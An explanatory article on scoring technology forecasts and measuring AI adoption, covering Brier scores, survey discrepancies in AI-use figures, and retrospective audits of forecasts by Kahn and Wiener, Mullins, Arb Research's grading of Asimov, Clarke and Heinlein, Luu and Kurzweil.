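# What scoring past technology forecasts teaches about forecasting AI adoption

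## How a forecast is scored and how AI adoption is measured

Technology forecasting means estimating when a new technology will work, how well it will work and how many people will use it. Armies, ministries and companies have paid for such estimates since the 1940s, and popular writers have published them for even longer. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so researchers can conduct retrospective audits, which compare the forecasts with what happened. These audits are useful now because companies and governments plan around forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), and forecasters make them with methods that researchers have already scored, such as expert surveys and trend lines.

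### What makes a forecast checkable

An auditor can score a forecast only if it could turn out wrong, which rules out vague statements such as "AI will change business in the coming years." The forecast must specify a quantity (for example, the share of US firms that use AI), a date (the end of September 2026), a source for the number, and a rule for reading that source. Forecasters call the source and the written rule the resolution criteria.

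The data source a forecast names often decides whether it is scored as correct. For example, a forecast that half of US businesses would be using AI by the end of September 2026 came true on data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, but failed badly on data from the US Census Bureau. Ramp's index of the share of firms that pay for AI products stood above half in September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Census Bureau, which surveys employers every two weeks, put AI use at 24.6% for the fortnight ending 4 October, in the figures charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the forecast had named no source, the forecaster could claim success and a critic could claim failure, both citing real data.

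The source used to score a forecast can also change after the forecast is made. Since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that the old name was AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison compares the two wordings and traces the change to an executive order. Anyone who forecast the Census figure for the end of 2026 before the change now has to decide whether answers to the new question count. Good resolution criteria settle this in advance, for instance by naming a second source to use if the first one changes.

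### Scoring a date

Many older forecasts name an event and a year. Suppose a forecaster wrote in 2010 that electric cars would make up half of a country's new car sales by 2020, and sales passed the halfway mark in 2023. The horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it is about, was ten years. The signed timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date:

2023 − 2020 = +3 years.

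If sales had passed half in 2018, the error would have been −2 years. A plus sign means the event came later than forecast, and a minus sign means it came sooner.

To call the forecast a hit or a miss, an auditor has to choose a tolerance window, which is how early or late the event may come and still count. The car forecast is a hit if the window is five years either way, but a miss if it is two. The auditor can also set the window as a share of the forecast's horizon. At 30%, a ten-year forecast can be off by three years and a five-year forecast by eighteen months. A reader who does not know the window can therefore learn very little from a hit rate.

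The average signed error shows whether forecasters tend to be too optimistic about speed, but it can hide large misses. Two forecasts that miss by +6 and −6 years have an average signed error of zero. To measure how far off forecasts typically are, an auditor has to average the sizes of the errors and ignore their signs. The auditor also has to count forecasts of events that haven't happened. If a forecaster predicted something for 2015 and it still does not exist in 2026, the error is at least +11 years and growing. Leaving that forecast out because there is no actual date to subtract from makes the whole collection look more accurate than it was.

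### Scoring a probability

Careful forecasters often give the probability of an event instead of predicting its date. The usual way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

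Say one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 25%, and the event happened:

- 10% forecast: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- 25% forecast: (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, or about 0.56

Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so both forecasters did worse on this question than someone who knew nothing and answered 50%. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and about 0.06. The bolder forecaster would then have beaten the other by 0.05, but instead did worse by 0.25.

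Whether that was a sensible bet depends on how likely the event really was. If its true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the score comes out on average at

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

No forecaster can remove the term *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own error, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe, with no shading for effect. If the true chance was 25%, the forecaster who says 25% averages about 0.19 and the one who says 10% averages 0.21. That gap of roughly 0.02 is tiny beside the swing from 0.01 to 0.81 on a single question, so it takes a great many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "happened" and "did not happen", which doubles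 every score. Some tournaments publish results on that scale, and readers should check before comparing.)

An auditor can test a forecaster's calibration by checking whether all the events the forecaster gave a 10% chance happened about a tenth of the time. If 24 out of 100 such events happened, the 10% forecasts were too low. A single event cannot show that a 10% forecast was a mistake, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten.

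A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a city where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16, so a useful weather forecaster has to score lower than that. On a set of questions where half the events happen, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so 0.16 would be a fairly good score.

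A score means little without a baseline forecast, a simple rule that anyone could have followed. For quantities, the simplest baseline is "no change". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a member of the Federal Reserve Board's staff, reports that the share of US workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by 9.7 percentage points in a year, to 40.7% in November 2025. Someone who had forecast 35% a year earlier would have missed by 5.7 points. A no-change forecast would have been 31% and missed by 9.7 points, so the forecaster's error would have been about 41% smaller. But nearly everyone expected AI use to rise, so beating "no change" shows little skill. For a quantity that is already rising, a baseline that assumes the trend continues is a harder and fairer test.

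### Capability, reach, intensity and revenue

Forecasts about AI have a further trouble, which is that "AI adoption" can refer to several quantities that move at different speeds.

Capability is what an AI system can do in a test, regardless of who uses it. It can jump on the day a company releases a new model while work in most offices stays the same, so it is a poor guide to how people use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed American workers up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they perform and which ones they use generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but for every task, at least 30% of the people who perform it did not use generative AI for it. Workers with the same duties and access to much the same technology made different choices about using it.

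Reach is the share of people or firms that use AI at all in a given period, so one survey can give several valid figures depending on the period chosen. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 US workers in autumn 2025, 12% used AI daily, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half used it at least a few times a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. By August 2026, daily use had risen to 16% and use at least a few times a week to 32%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

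Intensity is how much people use AI. One measure is the share of all work hours in which AI assists. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, publishes it from the survey that Bick and colleagues run. Workers report how many days in the past week they used generative AI and how long they used it on those days, choosing from bands such as "15 minutes to 1 hour". The bands are wide, so a person on a 40-hour week who picks that one for all five days could have used AI for anywhere from 1.25 to 5 hours, or 3% to 12.5% of the week.

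Many people can use AI without using it much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that more than two thirds regularly use AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, the economist Nathan Goldschlag cites a similar contrast among workers. In late 2024, about 27% of US workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and the time they saved came to 1.4% of work hours.

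The revenue of AI sellers roughly equals the number of paying customers, times the use per customer, times the price of a unit of use. If the number of customers grows by 10%, use per customer doubles and the price halves, revenue grows by only 10%, so revenue alone doesn't show that use per customer doubled. Revenue can also grow while reach stays the same. Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment in AI. Counting customers doesn't fully measure reach either, because people also use AI without paying for it. The FRED Blog cautions that the Ramp index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

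### Late 2025: 18%, 41% or 78%

Even estimates of reach alone vary widely. Goldschlag collected estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. Allen's note compares three of the better surveys for the end of that year.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms, about 20,000 responses a round | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
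| Real-Time Population Survey (Bick and colleagues) | Individuals, 5,000 to 6,000 responses | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Business executives, 1,032 responses | Share of the labour force at firms using any of seven AI-related technologies | 78% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | The same executives | Share of the labour force at firms using language models to generate text | 54% |

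Much of the spread in estimates of AI adoption comes from the unit being counted. If an economy has nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 210, and the only AI users are half the staff of the large firm, then 10% of firms use AI, 35% of workers use AI, and 70% of workers are employed at a firm that uses AI. Employment in the United States is also concentrated in large firms. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

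Allen considers the unit and the make-up of the samples the biggest cause of the differences. The Census Bureau's own data allow a partial check. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper, reports that the same Census survey yields 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The 78% figure is also employment-weighted, so something else must account for the other 46 points.

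Wording may be one reason the surveys' estimates differ. The Atlanta Fed's list of seven technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and its adoption rate falls from 78% to 54% when only text generation is counted. The Census Bureau asks only about the last two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked more narrowly about AI in "producing goods or services". Allen suspects that firms used to the older question may still take the new one to mean substantial use. Within a single Census Bureau questionnaire, 23% of firms (41% weighted by employment) said their *workers* use AI in their tasks, well above the rates for use in a business function.

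Survey results may also depend on who fills in the form. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are best placed to know what their firm uses, and Goldschlag notes that government forms may go to a junior employee, though researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the last Census rounds of 2025, about 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know". Even if all those firms used AI, the adoption rate would rise only to about 29%, so these answers cannot explain most of the gap. The "do not know" share has since reached 13.9%, after the switch to "Super Intelligence", although IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) stresses that no one has shown that the new name caused the rise.

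Executives may also slant their answers. Allen thinks leaders now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas a few years ago worries about data security discouraged them from reporting it. Workers sometimes use AI without telling anyone. In the worker survey, 41% report using AI, while 32% of employees work at firms that report AI use to the Census Bureau. Unless the two surveys cover different populations, some workers must be using AI at firms that answer "no".

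Allen advises matching the survey to the question. The Census survey is the best source for the share of businesses that use AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey is the best source for the share of workers who use generative AI on the job. The Atlanta Fed's 78% works as an upper bound on the share of people who have access to AI at work, since it counts every employee of an adopting firm, including those who have never used the firm's AI.

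## Old technology reports checked decades later

Few forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s named a data source or a rule for reading it, so auditors today have to supply both, either by asking a panel of judges or by searching the public record. Four audits have scored large sets of old forecasts this way and reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from how the auditors picked the forecasts and what they counted as correct.

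### Forecasts about computing did best

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list and found that about 45 of the innovations had arrived on time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the grading. Eight judges independently graded each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that came true and 3 for one that had not come true yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

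Averaging the judges' grades can fail a forecast that most of them think came true. If five judges grade a forecast 2 and three grade it 3, it fails with an average of 2.4, while a forecast that four judges grade 1 and four grade 3 passes with an average of 2. The judges also disagreed about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. The futurist Andy Hines later regraded the list on his own and decided that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close, so counting near misses would raise the success rate to 74%.

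Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found about 80% correct in computers and communication, and less than about 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and widespread business use of computers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar gap in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons,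 protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data.

Albright attributes the success of the computing and communication forecasts to trends that were already steady in 1967, when capabilities were rising and costs were falling. That is plausible, but forecasters may also have made easier claims about computers. "Pervasive business use of computers" is a much less demanding forecast than hibernation lasting months. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 polled other experts on how likely each innovation seemed, so auditors have no baseline for judging which successes were hard to foresee.

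Kahn and Wiener do seem to have been far too confident. They put the share of the list that they themselves agreed with at roughly 90–95%, and they kept a separate list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they presumably gave each of the main 100 a better chance than that. Suppose they put 90% on each. With 45 successes and 55 failures, their Brier score would be

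0.45 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.45,

against 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that the book was no attempt to predict "any particular aspect of the future", so they might have rejected this scoring.

### What the auditor accepts as a hit

The 81 military statements received an average grade of 0.76. Kott and Perconti compare this with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for horizons of 11 years or more. The military forecasters may have been better, but the two audits also used very different rules.

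Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti accepted a technology if, by 2020, someone in any developed country had built a system and either qualified it through tests, put it on sale or used it at least experimentally. This was reasonable because armies often field a new weapon only when a war makes it necessary, so counting weapons in service would mix a forecast about technology with one about politics. But the rule measures capability and not adoption, so a robotic vehicle that passed its tests would score 1 even if no army bought it.

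The rule also sets no limit on early arrival, so a technology that came 15 years sooner than forecast still scores 1. Partial credit had less effect, since 71 of the 81 statements scored either 0 or 1. If only statements graded above one half count as correct, the success rate is 59 of 81, or 73%.

Some of the researchers' choices made the test harder. They deleted the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available by 2020", and they published in 2018, two years before the forecasts' target date. However, they excluded publications and statements too vague to grade, which leaves out some of the worst forecasting. They also did not count technologies that appeared but that none of the five works had predicted, which they regard as a serious limitation. Forecasters who make only a few safe predictions will do well on any audit that ignores what they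 missed.

### Scoring 435 long-range forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, published the evidence for each verdict, so readers can follow the scoring in detail. Mullins, an engineer at Bryce Space and Technology and a co-author of the 2013 paper, did the audit for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The grantmaker wanted to know whether the findings about technology forecasts also held for long-range forecasts on other subjects, such as population and the economy. The work went in five steps:

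1. Open Philanthropy chose 17 reports published between 1964 and 2000. One only cited other people's forecasts, which left 16.
2. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and dropped eight as impossible to assess. A fixed lexicon settled vague words. "A few" meant three, "soon" meant one to five years, and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. The analysts read "likely" as a firm prediction and discarded forecasts that said only "may".
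3. Researchers looked for at least two independent sources on whether each event had happened, and when. They managed to verify 435 forecasts, 67 of them from a single source.
4. They counted hits by the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues had used. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, that range replaced the rule.
5. For the statistical tests, Mullins removed 12 forecasts with timing errors of more than 23 years, which left 423.

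Of the 435 verified forecasts, 152 were hits, or 35%.

Some of the 12 outliers were probably forecasts that the researchers misread, as Mullins concedes. A 1964 report predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka fits that description and dates from 1942, which gives a signed timing error of −42 years. The outliers include an expert forecast with exactly these dates. Kott and Perconti's rule would have given the bazooka forecast full marks. In five of the 12 cases, the event happened before the forecast was published.

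### Did the forecasting method matter?

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of their forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

The last two columns of the table leave out the outliers, and the timing errors cover only events that happened, so Mullins's results may support quantitative methods less strongly than they appear to.

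| Method | Hits among verified forecasts | Events that happened at any date | Average size of timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 (48%) | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 (41%) | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert sourcing | 10 of 61 (16%) | 33% | 10 years |

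The gap between quantitative trends and expert sourcing has a p-value of 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large. But that calculation treats the forecasts as independent, and the expert forecasts were not, because 60 of the 61 come from one document, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (RAND Corporation, 1964). (Mullins's table of methods lists only one document for expert sourcing, but the table of documents includes one more expert forecast, from a US intelligence report of 2000.) According to *Delphi* (2016), Gordon and Helmer's report was the first published study to use Delphi, a method in which experts answer anonymously and then see a summary of the group's reasons.

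The 16% could therefore reflect the expert method, this particular panel, the questions Gordon and Helmer asked, or the state of knowledge in 1964. No statistical test on these data can separate these explanations. The two sets of forecasts also covered very different subjects. Gordon and Helmer asked their experts about things like general immunisation and reliable weather forecasts, while half of the quantitative forecasts come from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly and which governments count.

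The lead of the quantitative methods is just as fragile. Three documents supply nearly all of those forecasts, and their success rates are 68%, 43% and 20%. The highest rate is for *Outlook for Space*, a NASA report with 19 hits out of 28. Without it, the quantitative forecasts have 19 hits out of 52, or 37%, about the same as forecasts made with models. The researchers also said they needed a moderate amount of interpretation to check 79% of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space*, so their judgment strongly affected the results for the report that raised the method's score most. The qualitative trend analysis forecasts all come from one other NASA report.

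Mullins's audit also did not support the 2013 finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only a third of the expert forecasts it checked came true at any date, the lowest share among the five methods. This is weak evidence against the finding, because nearly all of those forecasts come from one report.

In 2012 Mullins completed an enlarged version of the defence study, which gives better evidence on method. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises it. Analysts reviewed 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055. Forecasts from numeric trends again did better than those from opinion, and with so many documents, one unusual report cannot decide the result. However, the forecasters chose their own methods, and people tend to use trend analysis where a good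 data series exists. Quantities with good data may be easier to forecast by any method.

### Did the horizon matter?

The two audits seem to disagree about whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Fye and colleagues reported success rates of about 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Mullins found 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% at more than 20 years, and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another.

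The tolerance window hides part of the difference between short and long horizons. The window is a percentage of the horizon, so forecasts with longer horizons are more likely to succeed by luck. Mullins estimated the chance of this by assuming that an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years, the longest horizon in the data (36 years) plus the largest timing error kept (23 years). For a horizon of *h* years, a window of 30% either way covers 1 + 2 × 0.3 × *h* years, counting the forecast year itself. Dividing by 59 gives the chance that a random guess succeeds.

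| Horizon | Error allowed | Width of the window | Chance of a lucky hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | ±3 years | 7 years | 12% |
| 20 years | ±6 years | 13 years | 22% |
| 33 years | ±9.9 years | 20.8 years | 35% |

The ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, almost three times the 12% this model gives for random guesses. Forecasts beyond 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, but the rate for guesses rises from 23% at 21 years to 38% at 36 years. Kahn and Wiener's book is one of Mullins's 16 documents, and 12 of its 32 verified forecasts (37.5%) were hits, barely better than the 35% for random guesses made in 1967 about 2000.

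Equal success rates can also hide larger timing errors in longer-range forecasts. In an appendix, Mullins compared the average size of these errors across three forecast-horizon bands. They were about 3.3 years smaller in the shortest band than in the longest, and 1.5 years smaller in the middle band. Both gaps are in the direction the scoring window would lead one to expect, but neither is statistically significant, and Mullins draws no conclusion from them because the data did not fit the test's assumptions. For someone deciding when to build a factory, an error of nine years is worse than an error of three, even if both forecasts count as successes.

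The 30% window cannot explain why the two audits disagree, because Fye and colleagues used the same window and still saw accuracy fall steeply after ten years, to 14%. The audits' success rates are close at around ten years (38–39% and 34%) and diverge only beyond that. Fye and colleagues discarded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, but that cannot be the whole reason, since the 11-to-20-year forecasts in Mullins's audit also did much better than 14%.

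The choice of documents probably explains more. Open Philanthropy picked its reports partly for analytical rigour. The two NASA reports supplied 65 verified forecasts, of which 34 (52%) were hits. If Mullins classed all of them as technology forecasts, the audit's other technology forecasts had 13 hits out of 63 (21%), much nearer the 2013 figure. Mullins's audit does not test the claim that forecasts for the next few years beat those for the next few decades, because it contains no horizon under ten years. The 2013 study and its extension, which both found short-term forecasts more accurate, are better evidence on that question.

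The audit also uses Mullins's chance model to make a bolder claim, that every method beats an uninformed guess. The test behind this claim assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing, and would have rejected that assumption only if the method did significantly worse. Expert sourcing, without its outliers, succeeded 17% of the time against 21% for chance, and passed because a shortfall that small could have been bad luck. Failing to show that a method is worse than guessing doesn't show that it is better. The 21% is also too low a chance rate for this comparison, because it averages over horizons from one year to 36, while the audit has none under ten. Averaged from ten years up, the chance rate is 25%. Quantitative trends beat that easily, but gaming and scenarios, at 31%, beat it only narrowly.

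Both audits also concluded that forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's conclusion rests on the 236 forecasts whose events happened. Mullins left the other 180 or more out of the average because there was no way to calculate how early or late they were. Some of these described conditions in a particular year, such as a growth rate up to 2000, so they could not come true late. The rest predicted events that are overdue and still have not happened, so the forecasters as a group were probably more optimistic about speed than the average suggests.

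### Why the audits teach less than they seem to

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's audit for Open Philanthropy but found its results difficult to learn from. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives seven reasons why old long-range forecasts are poor material for this kind of study. Mullins's audit addresses some of these problems fairly well and others not at all.

The most obvious problem is vague wording. One of Gordon and Helmer's forecasts was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins's lexicon helps by ensuring that analysts treat the same word the same way each time, but it can't recover what the forecaster meant, and 41% of the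 verified forecasts still needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the researchers found figures only for other years. Mullins's requirement of two sources guards against careless verdicts but excludes 326 of the 761 usable forecasts. If forecasts that are easy to check are also easy to get right, as may be true of population figures, the overall success rate of 35% overstates the accuracy of the full set.

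Muehlhauser also objects that old forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and later auditors can't recover that information. Under Mullins's lexicon, "likely" is read as "will happen". If a forecaster calls 100 events likely, meaning a 65% chance of each, and 65 of them occur, the audit records 35 failures even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

As a baseline, Mullins uses random guesses over 59 years, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing. This model assumes that every event will happen at some point in those years, and nobody forecasts by picking a year at random. Muehlhauser would prefer to compare the forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same period or with a simple extension of the earlier trend. It is too late to poll people from 1964, but an auditor could extend the trend for population, economic growth and other quantities with long data series.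 Mullins did not, so we still don't know whether the UN's population forecasts were more accurate than simply extending the trend of the previous decades.

Scoring old forecasts also cannot change the incentives the forecasters had. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the best-known long-range studies ever checked their forecasts, and forecasters who expect no check have less reason to be careful. Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so even a large gap in accuracy between methods cannot show that the method caused it. Mullins registered the study plan in advance, which limits an analyst's freedom to search for favorable results, but one report still supplied almost all of the expert forecasts.

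Finally, Muehlhauser questions whether past exercises resemble the forecasts people make today. Open Philanthropy's staff write theirs quickly, often about things with no earlier record to extrapolate from, but many of them have had calibration training that earlier forecasters lacked. By 2019 Muehlhauser had found no audit of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all seven problems. Open Philanthropy decided to keep attaching probabilities to its long-range forecasts and to score them as they come due.

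## The records of individual futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a simpler audit than Mullins's. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics often replied that people who think about the distant future have a poor record. Testing that reply fairly required people who had forecast technology but had not become famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky explains the choice of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Their stories had made them famous, so Karnofsky excluded the stories and paid to have their nonfiction and interviews scored.

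### Finding predictions in ordinary prose

The three writers left no numbered lists like Kahn and Wiener's. Arb Research, the consultancy Karnofsky hired, collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and picked out predictions with text searches and by hand. For each one, Arb recorded:

- the outcome, worth two points if the prediction was clearly right, one if it was unclear or nearly right, and none if it was clearly wrong
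- the horizon, which Arb usually had to estimate from the same author's dated predictions, because most had no date
- the difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on)
- the subject, which was either what technology could do or how it would interact with the economy or culture

Even counting the predictions takes judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had language models extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article, as Arb had done. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions on different runs. In a typical run, o1, an early reasoning model, found 15 predictions, while Arb had found 14. Ten of them matched, and seven of those got the same grade. Some of the difference probably came from o1 merging statements about space that Arb had counted separately. A better model would be more consistent, but someone would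 still have to decide whether a space station and a return to the Moon are one prediction or two.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years and excluded ambiguous cases and near misses from his success rates. In the last column of the table, those cases count as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without the ambiguous cases | Success rate if they count as wrong |
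|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls this record "fine", mainly because many of the successes were hard to foresee. For example, Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs. Among the predictions rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's easier successes obvious, such as the absence of time travel.

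Karnofsky expects people who forecast AI today to do better than the three writers because they put in more effort. The writers guessed casually, without probabilities or much evidence, and two of them were still right nearly half the time. Today's AI forecasters survey experts, weigh counterarguments and train their calibration. Karnofsky thinks their forecasts deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only as accurate as Asimov's.

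This argument depends heavily on the difficulty ratings, which the graders assigned decades after the predictions, when they already knew what had happened. Karnofsky disputes the rating for Clarke's 1964 prediction that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location. Arb lowered its difficulty to 3, but Karnofsky thinks it is one of Clarke's most impressive predictions.

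In the same tables, the three writers were right more often about what technology could do than about its effects on the economy and culture, a difference that matters for forecasts of adoption. Excluding ambiguous cases, they got 110 of 216 predictions (51%) right on capability and 61 of 173 (35%) right on economic and cultural effects. The second count comes from subtracting the capability predictions from the full set. Each of the three did worse on the economy and culture. Asimov got 32% of those predictions right, compared with 73% on capability.

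### Luu's stricter grading

Dan Luu, a software engineer, went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Most had been too vague to score or had written about dates still to come. Luu could give a meaningful rate to only three:

- the inventor Ray Kurzweil, with 4 of 59 right (7%)
- the business forecaster Patrick Dixon, with 10% for the 1998 book *Futurewise*
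- the physicist Michio Kaku, with 3% for roughly the first half of the 1997 book *Visions*

Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky graded too kindly, among other reasons because near misses should count as misses. Arb put near misses and unclear cases in one category, so Luu's rule would put Asimov's accuracy somewhere between 35% and 44%, and Clarke's between 40% and 47%. Both ranges are below Karnofsky's figures but well above 10%, and Luu accepts that the science fiction writers did clearly better than the futurists.

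Luu also found passages that predicted nothing but that Arb had graded "unambiguously right". One consisted of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Another said that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", which would be true whatever happened. Luu would have dropped both. Dropping such passages lowers the success rate if most of them were graded as correct, but nobody has regraded the whole set under Luu's rules to measure the effect.

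Two of Heinlein's predictions from around 1950 show how much a grade can depend on how the prediction is interpreted. Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). Arb took this to mean cheap commercial trips and graded it wrong. One reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready as soon as someone paid for it, and would have graded it right. Heinlein also predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb first graded this right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. The same reader objected that it was wrong, and Arb agreed to call it ambiguous.

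Reclassifying one prediction hardly changes the success rate in a large set. If one of Heinlein's 19 successes were reclassified, his rate would fall from 31.7% to 30.5% if it became ambiguous, or to 30.0% if it became wrong. In a small set, the rule for counting ambiguous predictions can determine whether a record looks good. Asimov made ten difficult, dated predictions about technology, of which five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous. His success rate is 83% if the ambiguous cases are excluded and 50% if they count as wrong.

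Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about how much careful methods improve a forecast. Luu's example is a model Karnofsky relies on to estimate the chance that AI will transform the world this century. The estimate ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and Luu objects that someone without deep expertise in computer hardware guessed that input. If so, the hundreds of pages around the guess do not make the result more reliable. Luu thought the 34% too high and the 88% too low, so the objection is to the model's precision and does not imply slower progress.

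### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many forecasts for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil reviewed the 2009 forecasts in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) and counted 102 of 108 as correct (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%) in a larger collection.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. In the first group of nine volunteers, 42% of the grades were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a website, the shares were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy.

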